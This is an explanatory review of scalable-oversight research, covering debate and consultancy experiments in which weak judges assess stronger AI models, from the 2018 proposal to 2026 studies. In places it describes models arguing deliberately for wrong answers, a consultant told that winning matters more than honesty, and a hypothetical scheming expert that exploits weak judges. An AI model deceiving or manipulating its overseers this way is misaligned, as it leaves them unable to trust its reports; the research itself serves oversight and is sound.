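# Can weak judges oversee strong models? Google DeepMind's experiments on debate and consultancy, 2024 to 2026

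## Debate and consultancy before July 2024

Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind also calls amplified oversight, is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways a weaker supervisor can accurately judge the work of a more capable AI. It is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly, so the result can be no better than the people's scores. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where people cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public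 policy or scientific experimentation, which a reader who does not understand the science has no good way to score.

In a simple example, a *judge*, which is the weaker model or a person, must answer a question about a short story it has not read: "What is Russell's greatest fear?" The judge chooses between "losing his mind" and "being lost and alone", the correct answer. In the baseline condition, direct question answering or *direct QA*, the judge has no help and can only guess from the wording. In *consultancy*, a single AI that has read the story, the consultant, argues for one of the answers, and the judge may question it. Experimenters usually pick the consultant's answer by coin toss, so half the time it argues for the wrong answer, and the judge does not know when. In *debate*, two AIs that have read the story argue for opposite answers, or one attacks the answer that the other has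 given.

Hiding the story from the judge creates an *information asymmetry*. This gap is artificial, since the judge may be the same model as the debaters, without access to the text. When the gap is in ability instead, everyone sees the same question, but the debaters are better at answering it. Most experiments with model debaters have also been *inference-only*, meaning researchers prompted existing models to play the roles without training them on the outcome.

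### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate as a safety method in the 2018 OpenAI paper *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two AI agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. Training rewards each agent only for winning. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent has any reason to cover for the other.

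Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that getting an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each debater raises whatever most damages the other's case, so the judge sees one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments rather than a full list of considerations for and against each place. The exchange stops at a statement that the judge can assess.

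The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, then at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy, both should tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In the original game, each debater chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Later experimenters mostly assigned one debater the wrong answer instead.

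Irving and colleagues supported their hope with a result from complexity theory, in which the human judge is replaced by an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge that only checks one proposed solution is limited to problems in NP, a class contained in PSPACE. For example, the question might be how many primes lie below some huge number. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range, with the two counts adding up to the total. If the total is false, at least one half-count is false too. Bob points to it, Alice has to split that half again, and after enough halvings they disagree about whether a single number is prime,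 which the judge can test.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who is limited but never errs, so it leaves open what real models and judges will do. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only", and they worry that people tend to grade an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the assumption of unlimited computing power by describing protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is bounded. More recent work has turned to debate's limitations, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites the example of the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

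Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs, one honest and one lying, each declared a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest program beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the images. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they could see the whole image, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Most of the experiments over the next six years made the same substitution.

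### Human debaters

Oversight is hard to test when an AI is more capable than its supervisors, because nobody can check the supervisors' verdicts. The usual solution is *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed into a research agenda in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenter picks a task that experts can do and the judge cannot, then tests whether the judge can match the experts with an AI's help.

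Debate experiments nearly always used QuALITY, the dataset that contains the question about Russell. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) assembled its 6,737 multiple-choice questions on articles that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the articles are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. A question counts as hard if most annotators got it wrong when they had 45 seconds to search the text and answer, but annotators with unlimited time got it right. New readers with unlimited time scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on the hard half. Later debate experiments tended to use the hard half, which doesn't include the question about Russell's fear.

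The first attempts at debate found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets of the story as evidence. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and snippets. Adding the arguments brought no further gain, possibly because the writers did not respond to each other's arguments.

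Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues then added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), where a new group of writers attacked the existing arguments. Sixteen selected judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the counter-arguments. Neither difference was statistically significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure did not reveal a benefit. This may be partly because the judges could search the story themselves and were already right about three times in four without help, so they had less need for an advocate.

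Michael and colleagues changed both things that might have held debate back. The only parts of the story their judges saw were short quotations that the debaters chose and the software verified as verbatim. They also used skilled debaters, with 12 of the 19 participants coming from New York University's debate team. After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round.

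This study also introduced consultancy as a baseline. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one expert whom the judge has no reason to trust tries to win the judge's approval, with nobody to contradict them. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

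The study had no separate direct QA condition, but the judges' opening probabilities provide a similar baseline. In 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%, so the judges began with little idea which answer was right. Their 84% accuracy is impressive from that starting point, but almost any honest quotation from the story would have been some help. The ten-point lead over consultancy is more telling, though still modest evidence, because it comes from 250 sessions and the consultancy condition began only four months into data collection.

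When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its lead over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used, and it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Under the scoring rule, a judge who flips a coin at the outset scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would on average have scored better by guessing at the outset.

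Michael and colleagues expected more skilled debaters to make judges more accurate, and more skilled consultants to make them less accurate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that a better debater might avoid. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it more thoroughly. The researchers conceded that dishonest debaters would improve as well, so the question had to be tested with stronger models.

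### Model debaters

Radhakrishnan (2023), in Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained the debaters rather than only prompting them. The debaters started as versions of Claude 2. Each wrote a single opening argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. Reinforcement learning rewarded each argument based on how much higher the judge model scored its answer than the rival answer. The judge learned in parallel from the correct answers.

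On 500 held-out QuALITY questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 77.7% after 50 steps. A "blind" judge, who saw only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67%. That is high for questions about fiction it could not see, perhaps because the wording of the options hints at the answer. Debate added about six to eleven points over the blind judge's accuracy. The debaters became more persuasive with training, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their strength and the judge's accuracy, and suspected that the models of the time were too weak to show one.

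A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find that link in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates ran for three rounds, and a tool marked each quotation as verified or unverified. To make a debater more persuasive without training it, they used *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model drafts N arguments, here up to 32, and another model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo argued with N set to 16. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same word limit, so neither protocol gained from length.

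| Judge | Direct QA | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge with access to the full story reached 92.5% accuracy, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by hiding the text.

They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is the chance that the correct side wins, so a 200-point advantage for the correct side corresponds to 76% accuracy. Models with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when defending correct answers, and judges of their debates were more accurate. The overall rating requires no answer key, so on this evidence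 a developer can improve judges' accuracy by selecting for winning debates during training.

By contrast, the judge became less accurate as Khan and colleagues selected harder for persuasive consultants. They suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers, which left more room to improve at defending false ones.

The 54% accuracy of model judges in consultancy is somewhat suspect, however, because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to a later remark by Michael. The consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time, only slightly less than 54%. Debate's 22-point lead therefore reflects the judge's readiness to believe the consultant as well as the weakness of consultancy. Human judges are the better comparison, and with them debate led by ten points, the same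 margin that Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters.

### What QuALITY could not test

By early 2024, experiments had found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, but almost all of this evidence came from QuALITY, with debaters who had the one document that settled the question. The debaters could also prove what the document said by using a tool that verified their quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the tool, judges became less accurate, since a debater with the wrong answer could invent evidence for it. Verified quotations would not be available in the same way to a debater who understands a mathematical proof better than the judge does.

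Khan and colleagues also tried debate without a hidden text and reported the results in an appendix. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When GPT-4 debated before a weaker judge, Claude 2, the judge did no better than it did alone on tasks such as the exam-style benchmark MMLU. The researchers guessed that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from them. Debaters with the wrong answer also tended to concede, which raises the judge's apparent accuracy, but this effect would disappear if they kept defending their answers. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive case.

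Those were side results on older models, and Khan and colleagues thought the weaker-judge setting was worth trying again with the next generation. That setting is also closer to the original problem. A superhuman AI would differ from its human judge in both reasoning and knowledge, and giving the judge the right document would not close the gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (July 2024), which tested debate on nine tasks, six of them with no hidden text.

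## July 2024: debate against consultancy and against no help

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues built their tasks from existing question sets and cut every question down to two options, one correct and one wrong, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time. They drew 128 questions for each task. The whole study took about five million model calls.

Three of the tasks were *extractive*, meaning that the debaters and consultants could read a text that the judge could not. One was QuALITY. Another was BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a judge may already know some of the answers. The third used GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, and the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

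Five *closed* tasks had no hidden text, so the judge could be at a disadvantage only in knowledge or reasoning. GPQA was used again, this time without the explanation, along with MMLU and TruthfulQA. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the judge had to choose between two short computer programs, only one of which produced the right number. PrOntoQA consists of artificial logic puzzles built on statements such as "Fae is a cat". The judge had to tell a correct chain of reasoning from a copy in which the team had negated the statements.

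The *multimodal* task, MMMU, combines college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played all the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge on MMMU, where the judge and debaters had equal information and ability. Therefore, only the five closed tasks test a judge that is weaker than the debaters but has the same information.

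### How the exchanges ran

Each debate lasted three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time, so each saw only the other's arguments from earlier rounds. They were instructed to look for the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument in the second round and to answer criticisms of their own in the third. They reasoned privately before each turn, and the judge saw only the finished argument. For each turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted four arguments and chose one as the most persuasive.

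On extractive tasks, a quotation checker like Khan and colleagues' verified a quotation only if it matched the article exactly. One BoolQ question asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The debater assigned "true" quoted this and argued that the cystic duct was therefore part of the common bile duct, and so essentially the same structure. Its opponent used the same sentence to show that they are separate. The checker marked the first debater's quotation as unverified because an ellipsis had broken the exact match, but it could not detect the bad inference.

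Consultancies also had three rounds, and the judge asked a question between rounds. The consultant was told that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and the judge was told that the consultant might be arguing for either answer. In one consultancy on TruthfulQA, the consultant had to defend the claim that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked which program had won and against whom. The consultant named a program, Handtalk, but no opponent, and then made a vaguer claim about the 1990s. The judge noticed the evasion and chose 2016, the correct answer according to the dataset.

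Like Michael and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. They ran every consultancy twice, once with the consultant assigned the correct answer and once with the wrong one, so the judge learns nothing from which side the consultant takes. A judge that agrees equally often with right and wrong consultants scores exactly 50%, however often it agrees. To score higher, it must find arguments for the correct answer more convincing than arguments for the wrong one.

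The comparison was slightly uneven. Both protocols had a limit of 150 words a turn, so a debate could give the judge 900 words of argument and a consultancy only 450. Khan and colleagues had equalised the length. Best-of-four selection also applied only to the debaters. Neither difference is likely to explain much, since the team found little effect when it cut the number of rounds or drafts.

### Results with assigned answers

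Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both the extractive and the closed tasks. The advantage on mathematics, logic and general knowledge extends the earlier results on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the multimodal task. The main text describes consultancy as significantly worse than the other protocols, but an appendix lists this task as an exception to the low *p*-values for debate against consultancy. The task has only 128 questions, so a moderate difference could easily miss significance.

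The comparison with direct QA came out differently for different judges:

| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks | Multimodal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

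The *p*-values come from paired permutation tests. The same questions appeared under both protocols, so the researchers could swap the two results at random within each question and see how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. They did this 10,000 times and called a difference significant if *p* was below 0.05.

Debate's advantage over direct QA on the extractive tasks is unsurprising, because the judge has no access to the text. Debate did worse in the more demanding comparison, with a judge who reads the article. Every judge, even Gemma 7B, did better with the whole article than with the debaters' selection and interpretation of it. Kenton and colleagues concluded that information is best used directly, "even by a weak model", in which case a person with time to read the document would not need the debate.

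That option does not exist on the closed tasks, where only one of the four judges benefited from debate. Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments, and pointed out that Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, so its results show little about oversight by a weaker judge. On that reading, debate brings "either small or no benefit" over leaving the judge alone.

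Even this may be slightly generous, because four judges gave four chances of a significant result. Bonferroni's correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, and GPT-3.5's was 0.037. Gemini 1.5 Pro's result can reasonably be set aside, but Gemma 7B's is harder to dismiss. Scalable oversight is meant for judges far weaker than the AI they supervise, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in this study, did better on closed tasks without the debate. If debate works only when the gap in ability is within a certain range, a developer needs to know where that range ends, and four judges are too few to determine that.

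### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Debate's clearest win was over consultancy, but Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably "a weak baseline to beat" because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to the ordinary case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, but it reports debate's advantage only over consultants assigned the wrong answer half the time. A chatbot that picks its own answers is usually right much more than half the time.

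Roger (2024) had proposed a stronger baseline in *Open consultancy* four months before the study appeared. Regular consultancy assigns the expert AI a side and, during training, rewards it with the judge's estimate of how likely that side is to be correct. Roger's version keeps that reward but lets the expert pick the side. After training, the user accepts whichever answer the expert picks, without a judge.

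Roger argues that letting the expert choose its answer loses almost nothing compared with regular consultancy, even if the AI might be *scheming*, meaning that it pursues its own aims while appearing cooperative. Let *c*₊ be how convincing the expert can make the correct answer to a given question, and *c*₋ how convincing it can make the wrong one. If training rewards the expert only for being convincing, it will pick the correct answer whenever *c*₊ is greater than *c*₋, whatever its other aims. Regular consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance.

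Roger also described a case in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose correct answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's assessments are very noisy, and the expert cannot predict the noise. A judge who compares two arguments once will pick the right one only slightly more than half the time. An expert trained on many such assessments can learn that correct answers get higher rewards on average, and will then choose them every time. Roger gave a 0.7 probability that open consultancy would beat both regular consultancy and debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the expert by reinforcement learning.

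Akbir Khan, the lead author of the earlier study of persuasive debaters, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A skilled consultant could argue equally plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either argument alone. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and each debater's attacks on the other's case, and has to choose between them. If the wrong answer is at least as convincing as the right one in consultancy, a scheming expert that can choose which answer to defend will exploit this whenever it wants to. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very capable AIs, but thought it was an open empirical question when the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

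In a reply to *Open consultancy*, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate and consultancy experiments also argued for keeping the coin toss. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge could reach 90% accuracy by deferring to it completely, without supervising it at all. That score would measure the model's ability, not the protocol. When the model is equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer, it is easier to see how much useful information the judge gets from the exchange. The researcher thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

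### When the model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues tested open versions of consultancy and debate. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In *open debate*, one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer, and the antagonist defends the other one. When Gemini 1.5 Pro chose, it was right on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the multimodal questions.

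Overall accuracy can mislead. On these figures, a judge who always agreed with the consultant would be right on 84 of 100 closed questions, but wrong on all 16 that the consultant answered incorrectly. If the judge's verdicts served as the reward in training, the consultant would be rewarded as much for each wrong answer as for each correct one, so training would reinforce its errors too.

Let *r* be the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and *w* its accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Overall accuracy on the closed tasks is 0.84*r* + 0.16*w*. The judge approves a correct answer with probability *r* and an incorrect one with probability 1 − *w*, so training on its approval gives correct answers an advantage of *r* + *w* − 1. For the judge who always agrees, *r* is 1 and *w* is 0, so the advantage is zero. A more sceptical judge with *r* at 0.8 and *w* at 0.5 would be only about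 75% accurate overall, nine points below the judge who always agrees, but training on its approval would favour correct answers because it would approve them 30 percentage points more often than incorrect ones.

This also strengthens the case for assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss. The judge's accuracy is then (*r* + *w*)/2, which rises and falls with the same quantity, *r* + *w*, so it is a better guide to the value of the feedback than an accuracy figure dominated by questions the consultant already answers correctly. However, *r* and *w* can differ between open and assigned consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did about equally well in both when the consultant was right, but worse in open consultancy when it was wrong. They suspected that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average.

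In open consultancy, judges behaved much like the judge who always agrees. The team reported that judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer, so their verdicts provided almost no training signal. In open debate, judges sided with the protagonist less often. They were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

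Some of the improvement on wrong answers comes simply from the judge agreeing with the protagonist less often. A judge who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would reject half of the protagonist's wrong answers. But that judge would also reject half of its correct answers, whereas debate caused only a small loss of accuracy on those. The antagonist in these debates is a copy of the protagonist and would have made the same mistake if asked the question directly. Its ability to argue effectively for the correct answer anyway is some of the best evidence for debate in the study.

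On the extractive tasks, overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy than with open debate. On the closed tasks, the two were about equal when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged, but weaker judges did better with open consultancy. If the only goal is to get the most correct answers from a model that is usually right, deferring to it is probably the best approach. Kenton and colleagues were interested in training, so they cared more about whether the judge notices the model's mistakes, and debate did better by that standard.

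Kenton and colleagues' first version of these results understated the accuracy of open consultancy because their code used the weak judge's preferred answer in place of the consultant's. They found the error after Roger questioned the results in the comments on their post about the study, and they published corrected plots on 11 July 2024.

The open-role results are also less direct than they sound, because no model chose a side. The team took the existing assigned-role transcripts and kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave by itself. For debates, it labelled the debater with that answer as the protagonist. This method makes the overall accuracy of open debate almost the same as that of assigned debate. From the judges' perspective, the consultant could have been assigned either answer. If they had been told that a stronger model was defending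 its own choice, they would have had good reason to trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The findings about errors are also based on few questions. If the model answered 12% of the 384 extractive questions wrongly, that is about 46 questions, and the same calculation gives about 102 for the closed tasks and 37 for the multimodal one. All of these were ordinary mistakes by a model trained to be honest. A model that deliberately chose wrong answers might pick the ones it could defend best.

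Roger thought open consultancy was being judged by the wrong standard. He saw it as a way to extract what a model believes, so it would naturally fail when the model believed something false. He wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would learn to argue for the answer it believes, which prompting an untrained consultant cannot show. He also found the open-role plots hard to interpret because they left out direct QA. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell how many of the stronger model's mistakes the judges would have avoided by answering alone.

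## August 2024 to October 2026: why debate helped so little

About six weeks after the study appeared, Google DeepMind's safety team described its results more bluntly in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 20 August 2024), listing three disappointments. In theory, a judge who reads a debate should do about as well as one who has the full text, or better, but in the experiments it did significantly worse. On tasks with no hidden text, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The team also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, an effect it considered essential for debate to succeed in the long run.

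The August version described the July results more harshly. In July, Kenton and colleagues had called them "weakly promising signs" and described the benefit on closed tasks as small or absent. The August version described it only as absent, although one judge, GPT-3.5, had improved significantly. The July paper also counted the modest effect of stronger debaters in debate's favour.

In both accounts, the researchers suspected that the judges were limiting how much debate helped. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments were quite good but the models were "not very good at judging debates". Kenton and colleagues had suggested that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers fine-tune them to answer questions directly and choose fine-tuning methods using benchmarks in that format. The team planned to train model judges to imitate human judges better,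 and then to train the debaters. It reported on training debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the judge's performance stayed stable but accuracy levelled off.

One reader of the summary proposed another explanation, that the judges might have seen the questions during pretraining, which would leave debate little to add. A member of the team doubted that anyone had checked this in depth, but replied that it could not be the main cause. No protocol came close to 100% accuracy, so the judges had clearly not memorised some of the questions, and memorisation could not explain why debate helped so little on those. The team member suspected that the wording of the prompts mattered more.

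### Evidence from the July study

Some of the changes Kenton and colleagues had made to their setup concerned the debaters. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did letting the second debater read the first one's argument before replying. Choosing the best of four drafts made Gemini 1.5 Pro more persuasive but did not make judges significantly more accurate. The researchers considered the results on rounds and drafts mildly bad news, because choosing the best draft is a stand-in for training debaters to win.

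The team also tried giving the judge six worked examples, which brought no significant improvement. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no significant difference or made it less accurate, which surprised the team. They suspected that a weak judge with room to reason follows its own reasoning and disregards the debaters' better reasoning. Judges also tended to favour an answer because it came first or second, and this bias was stronger in debates than in the other protocols. Presenting the answers in both orders did not change average accuracy.

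The position bias fits the idea that models judge debates badly. The six worked examples count slightly against the idea that debate helped so little because the format was unfamiliar, since they should have made it more familiar. But a few examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for fine-tuning, which the team did not try.

The team also measured how persuasive five debaters were: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro (single-draft and best-of-four). Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings of them, and the team fitted Elo ratings to the results. Debater *i* should beat debater *j* with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*ⱼ − *E*ᵢ)/500)), so a 100-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.2)), or about 61%. Khan and colleagues had used 400 instead of 500, which gives 64% for the same lead.

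All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. For debate to work with more capable AIs, this advantage should at least not shrink as debaters improve, and ideally it should grow. On extractive tasks, it grew slightly with a debater's overall rating, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. On closed tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, and judges' accuracy varied little between debaters.

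Kenton and colleagues pointed out that on extractive tasks the judge relies on the debaters for facts it cannot look up. On closed tasks it can fall back on what it already knows. This pattern could arise because the judge ignored good arguments or because the arguments told it nothing new. The judge was the same model as the strongest debaters, so it may already have known what they told it. The debates had only opening statements, so the ratings do not measure skill at rebuttal. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, which does point to a flaw in their judging. The team speculated that the judges prefer text written by their own model family.

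The most direct evidence comes from 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, 12 on PrOntoQA logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater argued poorly. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to use that point. The same model played both roles, so it could miss a flaw as a judge that it had found as a debater.

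The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in one, the question could not be settled without outside information. In the other three, the judge was at fault, once through a logical error and twice through inattention. A better judge would not have helped much with the ambiguous questions, because the fault lay with the dataset. The sample is small and covers only the strongest judge, so it cannot show what went wrong when weaker models judged.

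*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports a debate experiment, modelled on the July study, that compared judges of different general ability on TruthfulQA. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' performance stayed constant. This is consistent with the judge's ability limiting the results, but a more capable judge would probably also do better on TruthfulQA without a debate.

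### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. In their version, a model acting as *proposer* writes a solution, and the same model acting as *critic* decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic.

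The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must produce a hidden grid exactly. The researchers tried three debater-judge pairs on code and two on the puzzles. In every pair, the debater was better than the judge at solving the tasks alone, sometimes by a wide margin. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

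They scored judges by macro-F1. For the verdict "correct", precision *P* is the share of the judge's approvals that are right, and recall *R* is the share of correct solutions that it approves. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60% of solutions are correct and the judge approves everything, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because its F1 is 0.75 for "correct" and zero for "incorrect".

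Judges' macro-F1 was 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy on three of the five pairings, and there was no significant difference on the other two. One 14-point gain shrank to 7 when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, which supports the Google DeepMind team's suspicion about prompts. Judges improved mostly because they approved fewer wrong solutions, much as they had in the open debates of July 2024.

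In June 2026 the researchers added mathematics problems. The table shows macro-F1 for all eight combinations, including a condition in which the judge saw the solution without any arguments, the closest equivalent to judging unaided.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
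| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But in that case debate beat consultancy only because the consultancy proposer persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions. The judge did just as well seeing the solution alone as it did with debate. Debate clearly beat that solution-only baseline in the first three rows, and beat it by about five points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics. This is still a better result than the July study's, with a judge that is truly weaker and sees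 everything the debaters see.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split in the original five pairings by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In all five pairings the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone is not enough.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. One programming task asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. The judge traced the sample cases and accepted the program when there was no critic. When a critic objected, the judge worked through the objection, found that a tree of three nodes cannot have a total of three because the minimum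 is five, and rejected the program.

In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge confidently dismissed the objection. This is the clearest case outside the July transcripts of a good argument failing because of poor judging.

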